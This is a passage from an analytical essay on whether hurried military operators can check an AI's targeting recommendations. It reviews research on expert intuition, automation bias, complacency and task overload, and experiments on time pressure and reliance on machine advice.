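But if the software does the recognising, the officer gets the conclusion without the experience that makes an expert's first idea good. She can still do the second step and imagine the attack, but this would not reveal a mistake about the target, because a missile fired at a fishing boat would work just as she imagined. She might still catch the mistake if she has the expert's ability to notice that something doesn't fit, which Kahneman and Klein regard as a mark of real expertise. To use that ability, she has to look at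 the situation as well as at the software's summary of it.

### When quick judgements deserve trust

Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgement, and Klein had spent much of his admiring experts. They expected to disagree, but ended up agreeing that people develop reliable intuition only if two conditions hold. The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, meaning signs that predict what happens next, and people must have had enough practice, with quick, clear feedback, to learn those cues. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that such expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions.

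Confidence is a poor substitute for these conditions, because a lucky guess and a skilled judgement feel the same to the person making them. Skill in one task also doesn't guarantee skill in a similar one. A review that Kahneman and Klein cited found real expertise among photo interpreters but poor performance among intelligence analysts, and the officer on the destroyer has to do some of both jobs.

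Combat may well be regular enough for an officer to develop reliable intuition. Kahneman and Klein put warfare in the same class as poker, where the outcome is uncertain but good moves reliably improve the odds. But an enemy who knows which cues the officer relies on can fake them.

Practice is a bigger problem, because a naval officer can spend a whole career without having to decide whether to fire on an approaching boat. Exercises can provide practice and immediate feedback, since the organisers know which boats are hostile. But if every approaching boat in an exercise is an attacker, the crew will learn to treat every alarm as genuine.

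Real operations provide worse feedback. An officer who holds fire finds out that she was right if the boat sails past, but if she sinks it, she may never find out whether it was going to attack. Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein describe a doctor in the early twentieth century who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. A unit that counted everyone it killed as an enemy would confirm its own judgement in a similar way.

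To check AI recommendations by intuition, the officer would also need to be able to sense when the software is wrong. Knowing boats well is only part of that skill, because the software can make mistakes that no person would. Some of its errors may follow a pattern that people could learn, such as occurring more often with old images. But errors are rare in a good system. If 6 percent of recommendations are wrong, an officer who sees 20 of them has a 29 percent chance of seeing no errors, and she would need to see about 500 recommendations to see 30 errors. Even then, she would learn the pattern only if someone told her which recommendations were wrong, and a software update could change it. Exercises with planted errors could provide examples much faster.

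An experienced commander's quick reading of a familiar situation deserves some trust, but a hunch about an unfamiliar system's output deserves little, even when the hunch is that the system is wrong. Kahneman and Klein conclude that algorithms outperform people when cues are very weak, because algorithms use them consistently, and when the setting is very predictable, because people's attention lapses. An officer who overrules the software on instinct in those conditions will probably make more mistakes than one who accepts its advice.

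### Israeli commanders in a simulator

Few experiments on hurried decisions have used senior officers. *The Effects of Time Pressure and Completeness of Information on Decision Making* (Ahituv, Igbaria and Sella, 1998) reports an experiment with 29 top commanders of the Israeli Air Force in a training simulator. The commanders had to assign aircraft, some already flying and some on standby, to intercept an air attack. Over 74 sessions, the researchers varied whether the commanders had complete information and whether their time to decide was limited.

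Time pressure usually, but not always, made performance worse. Complete information usually made it better, but when time was short, it helped the top strategic commanders and not the mid-level field commanders.

One explanation is that the extra information takes time to absorb, and that the strategic commanders were better at picking out what mattered. But the groups also differed in rank and usual jobs, and with 29 people it is hard to separate these influences. The commanders were also making their own decisions rather than checking a machine's. Even so, the result gives designers reason to doubt that putting more evidence on the screen will help hurried console operators, who have more in common with the field commanders than with the strategic ones.

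The strategic commanders also changed their earlier decisions less often. That saves time when the first decision was sound, but a commander has to be willing to reverse a decision that came from a faulty recommendation.

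## Why busy operators depend on automation

Unlike the Israeli commanders, an operator with decision-support software leaves part of the work to a machine. To describe how large that part is, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide the work into four stages: filtering information, diagnosing the situation, recommending a response, and acting. At each stage, the level of automation is higher the less say the person has. On the destroyer, the range could look like this:

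| Stage | Low level | High level |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | The screen highlights every boat nearby | The screen shows only the most threatening boat |
| Diagnosing | The software lists several explanations for the boat's movements | It reports only that the boat is about to attack |
| Recommending | It lists several possible responses | It recommends a single response |
| Acting | It aims the weapon, and the officer fires | It fires without asking her |

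Designers can set the level of automation separately for each stage. For example, the software could infer the boat's intentions without any human input and still leave the response entirely to the officer. An officer in the loop and an officer on the loop may use the same software for the first three stages and have different roles only at the fourth.

Researchers combine stages and levels into the degree of automation, which rises when the machine takes on later stages or gives the person less say. This measure can't rank every pair of systems. For example, one program might show the officer a single boat and recommend nothing, while another shows her every boat and lists three responses. There is no accepted way to decide which is more automated.

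### Checking competes with other work

Complacency means monitoring a machine less because it has usually worked, and so missing what it leaves out. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey review the experiments and argue that complacency overlaps with automation bias, which psychologists had long treated separately, and that attention is central to both. Complacency appears when people have several things to do at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. The automated task is easier to neglect because it carries on without them, while the manual tasks stop if nobody does them.

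Experiments with a simulated life-support system for a space capsule support this view. Participants used a diagnostic program to help them find and repair faults. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that when the program gave a wrong diagnosis, 21 percent of participants followed it in one earlier experiment and 75 percent in another. The participants who followed it had generally not looked at the readings they needed to verify it. Only a minority of those who had looked at all the necessary readings followed the wrong diagnosis.

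In their own experiments, Manzey and his colleagues found two other ways people end up following bad advice. Some saw the contradictory readings but discounted them, and others looked at the readings without taking them in. A log showing that the officer opened the satellite image is therefore weak evidence that she checked it.

Skipping a check usually does no harm. If 6 percent of recommendations are wrong and each check takes 150 seconds, an officer spends about 42 minutes checking for every error she finds. If one recommendation in a thousand is wrong, she spends about 42 hours. Checking may be worth that time when an error means sinking a fishing boat, but someone with other urgent work understandably stops checking.

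According to Parasuraman and Manzey, experts, novices and teams all show these failings. They conclude that practice alone does not cure complacency and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. Their conclusion about training seems a little too pessimistic, since participants in the life-support experiments were less likely to accept a diagnosis without checking it if they had already seen the program fail.

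### Which task an overloaded operator drops

An operator whose workload index is above 100 percent has to choose what to leave undone. Wickens, Gutzwiller and Santamaria (2015), in *Discrete task switching in overload*, offer a model of that choice, called strategic task overload management. An operator is busy with one task while others wait, and at each moment either stays with it or switches. In the simplest version, a waiting task attracts the operator according to this sum:

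attractiveness = priority + interest + salience − difficulty

Salience is how strongly a task attracts attention. A ringing telephone is more salient than a message on a screen, and a task that the operator has to remember without a prompt is the least salient.

The model draws on 31 experiments. People who could switch tasks stayed with the current one about 60 percent of the time, and they preferred the easier of two tasks about 63 percent of the time. Only three studies looked at task priority, and their results were mixed. In one, a flight simulation, pilots were not necessarily more likely to start important tasks, but they spent longer on them once they did.

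Suppose the officer's telephone rings when she should be comparing the bearing with the boat's position. On an invented scale from 1 to 3, answering the call scores 2 for priority, 2 for interest, 3 for salience and 1 for difficulty. Difficulty is subtracted, so the total is 6. Checking the bearing scores 3, 2, 1 and 3, for a total of 3. The model therefore predicts that she will probably answer the telephone, although the check matters more. If the screen flashed a reminder and drew the bearing on the map, the check could score 3 for salience and 1 for difficulty, which would raise its total to 7.

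Wickens, Vieanne and colleagues tested the model in *Visual attention allocation between robotic arm and environmental process control*. More than fifty students operated a simulated robotic arm while looking after the life-support system. The diagnostic program worked for six trials and then, without warning, offered no diagnosis in the seventh. A head tracker recorded which task each student was facing. Across eight conditions, the model accounted for 96 percent of the variation in how the students divided their attention.

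That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers adjusted the model to fit the results. They left out priority, and they changed the minus sign in front of difficulty to a plus because the students had spent more time on the harder tasks. With only eight data points, those changes could account for much of the fit. Priority also had little chance to matter, since the researchers had told the students that both tasks were equally important. However, an earlier test with four tasks did find that priority had little influence.

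The change of sign is reasonable. With only two tasks, the students never had to choose among several waiting ones, and a hard task may be unattractive to start but difficult to leave. Wickens, Gutzwiller and colleagues (2016) explicitly predict this in *Time Sharing Between Robotics and Process Control*. It fits a well-known accident in which the crew of an L-1011 airliner became so absorbed in a possible landing-gear fault that they stopped monitoring their altitude and crashed into the Everglades. The officer could fail by never starting the check or by continuing it until there is no time left to act.

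*The Strategic Task Overload Model* adds the time already spent on a task as a fifth factor. In *The Status of the Strategic Task Overload Model (STOM)*, Wickens and Gutzwiller (2017) report growing support for the model and unresolved uncertainties. It is too early to use the model to predict which tasks a particular crew will drop, but it gives commanders good reason to doubt that operators will do a check just because they know it is important.

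### Using a machine one does not trust

Operators can depend on a machine without trusting it. In *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, Wickens defines trust as an attitude and dependence as behaviour, and notes that the correlation between them is positive but often low. People who distrust a machine will still use it if their workload is too high to do without it, or if a supervisor or the company requires it, while people who trust it may do the task themselves because they enjoy it.

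The officer has 75 seconds for checks that take 150. Even if she suspects that the software confuses fishing boats with attack craft, she doesn't have time to finish the checks. Similarly, a reviewer whose superiors count the targets he approves may approve most of the items on a list even if he distrusts all of them.

Commanders learn little about whether operators rely too much on a system by asking how much they trust it, although trust is much easier to measure than reliance. It would be better to plant wrong recommendations and measure how often operators reject them. Telling operators to be more sceptical will also achieve little if they are already sceptical and only lack time.

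### More help and a harder fall

Wickens compares automation to a tree that falls harder the taller it is, because a higher degree of automation helps more when it works and does more harm when it fails. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues base this claim on their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. The table gives the average rank correlation between the degree of automation and each outcome. A correlation of +1 would mean that more automation always went with a higher value, −1 that it always went with a lower one, and 0 that there was no consistent relationship.

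| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Situation awareness means knowing what is going on, including what the machine is doing. The correlations show only the direction of the effects, because too few of the original papers reported effect sizes.

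The trade-off looked much steeper in six experiments where the more automated system recommended or carried out a response and the less automated one only helped people understand the situation. The correlations were +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. The researchers suggest that people who choose their own actions keep a better grasp of the situation, and they recommend leaving people some part in that choice if they may have to take over. But the −0.90 deserves much less weight than the other figures, because only two of the six experiments seem to have measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from Manzey's group.

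A breakdown in this meta-analysis means that the automation stops and people have to do the work by hand. The officer's main problem is software that keeps working and is wrong. The meta-analysis counted mistakes of that kind under situation awareness, where the correlation was weaker, and individual experiments disagree:

- In a robotic-arm experiment that Wickens (2021) describes in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, some participants steered along a guidance line and others had an autopilot that followed the line for them. After six correct trials, the line led into a table. The autopilot had helped more while the line was right, but it did more harm when the line was wrong, whereas the line by itself had cost very little.
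- Pilots in a study of ice on aircraft did worse with wrong advice than with no aid at all. The harm was greater if the aid recommended a response as well as identifying the type of icing.
- Manzey and his colleagues gave 56 engineering students one of three aids or none. One aid only diagnosed faults, another also recommended repairs, and the most automated one carried out the repairs once the student had approved them. Automation bias appeared whichever aid they had.

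Limiting the software to the early stages therefore does not necessarily prevent automation bias. In *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues had 56 people search for a target in a room of 48 objects, and some of the participants used a headset that gave cues to the target. For one group, the cue was wrong on 17 percent of trials. The cue that helped most when it was right was also the one people most often followed blindly when it was wrong. Although such a cue recommends no action, it determines the target for a soldier who looks only where it points.

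Some direct evidence supports keeping a person in the final decision. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports that, in a simulation of weapons release, the pilot responded faster on a monitoring task when he kept control of the release than under full automation. This suggests that the pilot was more alert, but not that he would have noticed a wrong target.

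The main challenge to the trade-off comes from the nuclear industry. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) studied licensed operating crews in a full-scale simulator, using software that helped the crews carry out procedures. Situation awareness improved as the degree of automation rose, and the researchers did not find the predicted harm to performance when something failed. They advise designers to be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

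Wickens and colleagues object that the study tested a failure in the plant, where a valve did not close, while the software kept working. The equivalent on the destroyer would be testing how the crew copes with a broken radio while the recommendations stay correct, and good software should help with that. Wickens and colleagues also point out that each condition had only eight crews, and that the situation awareness test covered which readings were important, not what the readings were. The operators' own ratings did follow the pattern that the trade-off predicts.

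These objections are convincing enough that the nuclear study doesn't refute the trade-off. But the gap it identifies in the evidence is real, since 14 of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used students. Wickens and his colleagues themselves say it is an open question whether the trade-off holds in complex real-world work.

### The first wrong recommendation

Wickens argues that people cope especially badly with a machine's first failure because they don't expect it at all. A good system may run for a long time before that first failure.

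Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, compared two kinds of first failure by an automated aid. Participants ran a simulated process-control system, most of them with an aid that diagnosed faults. After several trials of perfect advice, the aid gave one group a wrong diagnosis and another group no diagnosis. A control group worked without the aid throughout. Earlier comparisons of wrong and missing advice were harder to interpret because participants did not expect the two errors equally.

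When the aid was right, it made diagnosis faster and more accurate and reduced workload. Both failures undid some of that help. Participants who got no advice took longer and were somewhat less accurate, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. This is probably because people work the problem out themselves when they get no diagnosis, while a wrong diagnosis looks exactly like the correct ones before it.

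On the destroyer, missing advice could be more dangerous than it was in the experiment. If the software fails to flag a real attacker among hundreds of boats, the officer may not realise there is anything to diagnose. The experiment is better evidence about wrong recommendations, because she sees those.

The researchers recommend that a decision aid show lower confidence when conditions are uncertain. This would help the officer decide which recommendations to check when she can't check them all, but only if the aid's confidence falls when it is likely to be wrong. If it reports 94 percent confidence for a type of hull that was missing from its training data, the high score will discourage her from making the check she most needs to make.

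## What experiments on time pressure and machine advice found

Legal and ethical scholars often assume that people will approve an AI's targeting recommendations without checking them, as Shereshevsky (2026) notes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. A short decision window should make this more likely, since the officer on the destroyer can accept a recommendation in a second but needs minutes to check it. Researchers have tested this by giving people a machine's advice and varying how long they had to respond. Hurried people usually rely on the advice more. Whether they also make more mistakes depends on how accurate the machine is, when its advice arrives, and how well they could have checked it.

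### Luggage on an X-ray screen

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids: The Impact of Time Pressure*, Rieger and Manzey (2022) had people screen X-ray images of luggage. Each person had 9 seconds for some images and 4.5 for others. Some worked alone, and others had a decision aid that was either highly reliable or much less so.

In one experiment, people saw the aid's advice before they inspected the image. Halving the time made performance worse, with or without the aid. In the other, people inspected the image first, saw the advice, and then gave a final answer. There, halving the time made performance worse only for people who had no aid.

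Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment, and participants using the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. This is hard to reconcile with blind acceptance, because someone who accepts every recommendation does exactly as well as the aid. The participants must have overruled the aid and been wrong more often than right when they did.

In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) measured how thoroughly people searched by having 45 novices uncover each image piece by piece with a mouse, in either 5 or 10 seconds. Those with 5 seconds detected threats less well, and when a bag contained no weapon, they uncovered less of it before answering. An automated aid that was right 85 percent of the time made performance worse overall, apparently because the novices alone did at least as well as the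 aid.

In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey (2022) had people search for letters in simulated medical images, with or without a highly reliable aid. Time pressure worsened the performance of people who worked alone but not of those who had the aid. People searched less when they were hurried, and also when they had the aid. Person and aid together always did worse than the aid alone. Hurried people still sometimes trusted their own partial search over the aid's good advice.

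### When a hurried check helps

A little arithmetic shows how a check can do harm. Suppose there are only two possible answers, such as attacker or harmless boat, so that overruling a wrong recommendation always gives the right answer. Let r be the machine's accuracy, d the share of its errors that the person catches, and f the share of its correct recommendations that the person wrongly overrides. Accepting everything gives an accuracy of r. Checking gives:

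r − rf + (1 − r)d

Checking therefore improves accuracy only if:

(1 − r)d > rf

A machine that is right 90 percent of the time gets 900 of 1,000 recommendations right and 100 wrong. A person who wrongly overrides 5 percent of the correct ones adds 45 errors. If the same person catches half of the wrong ones, that removes 50 errors, and accuracy rises to 90.5 percent. If time pressure means the person catches only a tenth of the wrong ones, that removes 10 errors, and accuracy falls to 86.5 percent.

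The next table gives the share of errors that a person has to catch to break even.

| Machine's accuracy | If the person overrides 2% of correct advice | If the person overrides 5% of correct advice |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5% | 12% |
| 85% | 11% | 28% |
| 90% | 18% | 45% |
| 94% | 31% | 78% |
| 99% | impossible | impossible |

A mediocre check does more harm as the machine's advice gets better. Time pressure can make this worse by lowering the share of errors people catch and raising the share of good advice they reject after only a glance.

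The formula treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which they rarely are. Suppose the officer receives 1,000 recommendations to fire, 94 percent of them correct, and her hurried check catches 10 percent of the errors but also overrides 5 percent of the correct recommendations. She spares 6 harmless boats and lets 47 attackers through. The check is worth making only if sinking a harmless boat is at least about eight times as bad as failing to fire on an attacker. The equivalent judgement would be easy for a nuclear launch on a false alarm, but it isn't easy for a destroyer guarding a carrier.

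A commander can improve her odds by overruling the software only when she finds a definite contradiction, such as a bearing that points somewhere else. If she almost never overrides correct advice, even a check that catches few errors helps.

In some experiments, time pressure improved results because people rejected good advice less often. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (Tunstall and Rice, 2013) describes a 2009 study by Rice and Keller in which people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and performed worse than the aid did. People under time pressure tended to follow its advice and performed at least as well as it did. Tunstall and Rice then found that time pressure helped less when the target was easy to find. That makes sense, because people lose more by deferring to a machine when they can check well themselves.

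### How much more hurried people rely on advice

*Offloading Score* (2026) treats the link between time pressure and reliance on machines as firm enough to test a new measure of reliance against it. If the measure works, people given one hour for a programming task should score higher than people given four. Good evidence supports the link. In a simulated drone task, for example, *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* found that hurried people were more likely to depend on an aid for detecting targets. But the size of the effect varies a lot, and relying on a machine can mean several things.

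*Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, 2009) reports the experiment closest to military planning. Sixteen people, mostly MIT students, matched missiles to missions. They could build a plan by hand or call up a computer-generated one, which obeyed the mandatory rules but usually wasn't the best possible. Participants had five minutes in the relaxed version. In the hurried version, new orders reversed the missions' priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to replan.

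In the hurried version, the odds that people would use the automation more often doubled (95 percent confidence interval for the odds ratio, 1.16 to 3.42). Doubling the odds would, for example, raise a chance of one in three to one in two. The plans were not significantly worse, and the researchers found no change in the sequences of steps people used to build them.

The doubling is weaker evidence than it looks, because the new orders gave people a second plan to make, and so a second chance to call up the automation, as well as shortening the time. Calling up a plan also doesn't mean accepting it. The best performer in the hurried version called up the computer's plan but changed the assignment of a pair of missiles.

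Some participants refused to use the automation because they didn't know the algorithm or thought they could do better by hand. The researchers had the impression that these people suffered most from the change of orders. Others said afterwards that they should have used the automation in the last 90 seconds but had been under too much pressure to think clearly. One participant, an experienced US Air Force officer used to planning flights by computer, considered the automated plan good enough and changed his approach little under pressure.

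### What happened to the pathologists

The most detailed evidence on experts comes from medicine. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images. The experts assessed 20 images on their own, then assessed the same images two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they did half the images against a 10-second countdown.

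The AI was very accurate on about half the images and far off on many of the others. On average, it still brought the experts' estimates closer to the truth. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 percent, the threshold for one kind of DNA test. In 29 cases, an expert who had been wrong without the AI followed it to a correct estimate, while in 38 cases an expert who had been right followed it to a wrong one.

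The countdown did not change the number of overturned judgements, which was 19 with it and 19 without. The estimates in those cases were off by 28 percentage points on average with the countdown, compared with 19 without it, but with so few cases and such varied errors, that difference could easily be chance. Some of the 38 judgements might also have been overturned without any AI, since an expert who estimates 24 percent one day may well say 27 percent two weeks later.

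The experts did give the advice more weight under the countdown. The researchers measured how far each expert moved from the original estimate towards the AI's, on a scale from 0 for ignoring the advice to 1 for adopting it. An expert who first estimated 20 percent, saw the AI's estimate of 40 percent and settled on 30 percent would score 0.5. The average score was 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it.

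In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used regression to estimate the weight experts gave the AI's advice, and found that it rose from 0.41 to 0.48 under time pressure. If the AI's figure is 20 points above the expert's own, that increase raises the final answer by about 1.4 points. The effect is real but small, and giving the advice about half the weight is reasonable when it is independent and about as good as one's own estimate.

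The 2026 paper reanalyses the data from the 2024 experiment, so these papers are not independent confirmations. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) describes the same design with the same number of experts, so it probably uses the same data too. It reports that the countdown made experts rely more on the AI in general, but weakened their tendency to favour advice that agreed with their own mistakes.

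Experience seems to have mattered more than time pressure. In the 2026 analysis, reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-level scale of experience. The total drop from bottom to top was 0.18, about three times the effect of time pressure. The size of that drop is uncertain because only two of the experts had less than five years' experience.

### More bad advice followed, but little accuracy lost

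*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) found a much larger effect on reliance. Members of the public, recruited online, prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by working through a set of rules. The best medicine scored 1, an acceptable one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. The AI averaged 0.70.

In the larger of the two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Some had clocks on the screen, including one with a recommended limit of 60 seconds per alien. One group got the AI's advice before answering, a second got it after giving a first answer that they could change, a third got none, and a fourth got a mixture. Each cell in the table gives the figure without the clocks first, then the figure with them.

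| Advice | Average score | Seconds per alien | Wrong or second-best advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | – |
| Before answering | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| After a first answer | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |

People who saw the AI's advice first followed bad advice much more often when hurried, but their scores hardly fell. Without the AI, time pressure lowered scores by 0.15 points. Hurried people still did far better with the advice than without it.

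The hurried participants scored slightly higher than the AI alone, as expected from the break-even table, since an AI this inaccurate leaves plenty of errors to catch. The gain came mainly from the half who relied least on bad advice. They clearly beat the AI, but the other half did not. Each person's reliance on bad advice also stayed much the same throughout the session, so a commander could probably identify operators who accept too much by watching how they handle a few planted errors.

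The smaller experiment, with 159 people, alternated five-minute blocks with and without clocks. Those who saw the advice first followed 56 percent of the bad advice with the clocks and 51 percent without them, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference may have been small partly because people who had worked against the clock kept the same pace after it disappeared. If military staff do the same, reviewers who are used to a quota may keep hurrying for a while after headquarters drops it.

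A study using a military-style task found clearer harm. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft asked people to accept or reject automated advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. People used the advice less accurately with 12 seconds than with 25. They also caught fewer of its errors, according to a later summary by Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025). Making the automation more transparent improved accuracy but did not remove the harm done by the shorter time, so designers can't assume that a better explanation will make up for too little time to take it in.

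### Advice before or after one's own judgement

On the destroyer, the officer sees the recommendation before she has formed her own view. The luggage and alien experiments both suggest that forming a view first works better under time pressure. Luggage screeners with an aid did no worse with half the time if they looked at the luggage before seeing the aid's advice. When people prescribing for aliens made their own judgment first, time pressure raised their use of bad advice by 8 points, compared with 18 when they saw the advice first.

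Anchoring probably explains this. If the machine's advice comes first, it becomes the person's first answer, and a hurried person has less time to move away from it. The pathology results also fit this explanation. The experts had given their own estimates two weeks earlier, but when they looked at the images again, the AI's figure was already on the screen.

If so, time pressure should make people stubborn when they have judged for themselves first, and some evidence suggests it does. Swaroop and colleagues cite an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which people gave an answer, saw the advice, and could then reconsider. They usually relied on the advice less when they had less time to reconsider. Cutting the time before their first answer had no consistent effect. An officer who makes up her mind and then gets five seconds to consider the software's recommendation may keep her own judgment,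 whether or not it is right.

Judging a case before seeing the advice also takes longer. Under time pressure, the participants prescribing for aliens took 55 seconds when the advice came second and 41 when it came first. In an exploratory analysis, people prone to overreliance scored 70 percent on hard cases when the advice came second and 55 percent when it came first. Others did equally well either way, so they might as well see the advice first.

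In *Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023), participants judged whether aircraft were on course to come into conflict, either alone or with an aid that was right 75 or 95 percent of the time. To examine how the advice affected their decisions, Loft fitted a model in which a person gathers evidence for each possible answer until the evidence for one reaches a threshold. People mostly used the 75 percent aid as an adviser and did not count its recommendation as evidence. With the 95 percent aid, they did count the recommendation, which pushed them directly towards an answer. Those who trusted the aid more did this more.

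People who correctly rejected wrong advice also took longer than people who reached the same kind of answer without an aid. If that holds under a deadline, a short window will cut off the responses that catch errors. This is another reason to include wrong recommendations when measuring validation time.

The timing of machine help also matters in longer tasks. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) had 393 people read documents of varying trustworthiness and write an essay defending a decision. Participants had 10 or 30 minutes, and could use an AI chatbot for the first third of the time, the last third, all of it or none. People who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays when they had 10 minutes, but when they had 30 minutes, they wrote worse essays than people who began alone, and they remembered less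 of the documents.

Participants who started with the chatbot gained little from the extra 20 minutes. A headquarters that triples the time for reviewing a target file may also gain little if its reviewers begin with the machine's summary. The reviewers may not notice this, since participants' ratings of their own critical thinking hardly differed between the groups.

### Experiments with military participants

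Salatino and colleagues ran the closest test with soldiers. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy played drone operators and decided whether to attack a group of enemies. They had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide, with or without an AI's recommendation. When there was a recommendation, it appeared after they had read the scenario.

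The participants attacked in 96 percent of the cases that clearly called for an attack and 2 percent of those that clearly didn't. In moral dilemmas, where an attack could kill civilians but holding back could endanger allied troops, they attacked 60 percent of the time. The type of case was the only factor the researchers reported as changing the attack rate.

This result doesn't show that the soldiers resisted the AI. If it had recommended attacking in 60 percent of the dilemmas, someone who always obeyed it would have attacked as often as someone who ignored it. Measuring overreliance requires counting how often people agreed with the AI when it was wrong.

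The soldiers felt less responsible. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating fell from 75 to 69 when they had the AI, and from 73 to 71 when they had 4 seconds instead of 15. The researchers think the effect of time pressure supports the idea that hurry leads to overreliance, but a small drop in felt responsibility does not show that hurried soldiers follow bad advice.

Two larger military studies found less automation bias than many people expected. *What is Human in Judgment?* compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries. Everyone identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to trust the AI when it was wrong, according to Defense One (2026), and they scored nearly twice as high on knowledge of AI. According to the paper, the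 cadets' education may have helped, but the study can't prove this. The public also took part earlier, when people had less experience of AI.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments using a replica of a real targeting system, according to the abstract that Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*. The personnel were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. This difference disappeared when they got more detailed information.

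Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias and stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations. The study is good evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically defer to an AI. But preferring a human source is different from checking a machine's advice, and a person who distrusts a machine can still miss its mistakes. The participants also knew that nobody would die, and perhaps that researchers were interested in how cautious they were.

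Both studies compared groups of people or sources of advice, and neither compared short time limits with long ones. Breaking Defense (2026) describes a US Air Force experiment that put planners under severe time pressure, but the experiment compared AI tools with people instead of testing how people use AI advice.

### How far the results apply to commanders

The best-supported result is that people rely more on machine advice under time pressure, since this appears in several tasks and among experts as well as novices. The evidence on errors is mixed, so a commander shouldn't assume that a hurried operator is useless or that a reliable aid makes up for the hurry. Few participants accepted the advice blindly. In the larger alien experiment, even the hurried people who saw the advice first rejected about two-fifths of the bad advice.

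Students don't represent commanders well in tasks that depend on experience. A captain who knows the local fishing fleet should catch more errors than an MIT student, and the pathology results suggest that experience also makes people rely less on advice. The pathologists are more like commanders because they had years of practice and were doing part of their normal job.

But the pathologists had all the evidence in front of them. Even in 10 seconds they could look at the whole image, though less carefully. The officer has to gather most of her evidence, so extra time should matter more to her than it did to them.

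The AIs in these experiments were also wrong often enough for people to learn to be wary. In the alien-medicine experiment, the AI recommended something other than the best medicine 40 percent of the time, and the pathologists' AI was unreliable on about half the images. The experiments therefore probably understate how readily people accept the first error of a system that has been right for months.

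A countdown also reproduces the time pressure of a missile in flight better than that of a queue. Rosbach and colleagues point out that in practice pathologists feel pressure from the number of samples waiting, not from a clock on each one. Reviewers of machine-generated targets are in the same position and can run short of time without seeing a deadline.

High stakes may have the opposite effect. The Israeli participants were most reluctant to approve the system's strikes when many civilians might die, and the prospect of real deaths could make a hurried commander more likely to refuse or delay than to accept. None of these experiments reported how many planted errors trained crews caught in a system's recommendations under short and long time limits. Researchers could run that experiment now in military simulators, and it would be better evidence of how well the officer could check a recommendation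 in 75 seconds than another study of students.

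## Hesitating, waiting and refusing

Most experiments on machine advice test whether people accept too much of it, but a commander can also let the time to decide pass without acting. Suppose the boat keeps coming and the officer on the destroyer gives no order. She may have frozen and still be going over the same screen, she may be waiting for the bearing, or she may have refused because she has concluded that the software is wrong.

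To tell whether an officer is waiting, has refused or has frozen, the captain can ask her what she is waiting for and what she will do if it doesn't arrive in time. If she is waiting, she can answer both questions. If she has refused, she isn't waiting for anything. If she has frozen, she may have no answer or may ask for information she already has.

Officers who hesitate, wait or refuse need different kinds of help. More evidence helps an officer who is waiting, but may only give one who has frozen more to review. An officer who refuses may have good or poor reasons. The missile planners who wouldn't use a computer's plan because they didn't know its algorithm needed to see how well the algorithm had performed before.

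### Why experienced commanders stall

Decision inertia is psychologists' term for one form of freezing, in which people fail to commit to a choice in time because every option looks bad. In *Decision inertia*, Alison, Power and colleagues distinguish it from avoidance, in which people put a choice aside. People in decision inertia keep working on the choice, although they have little or no chance of learning anything new. The researchers had noticed this in experienced emergency commanders.

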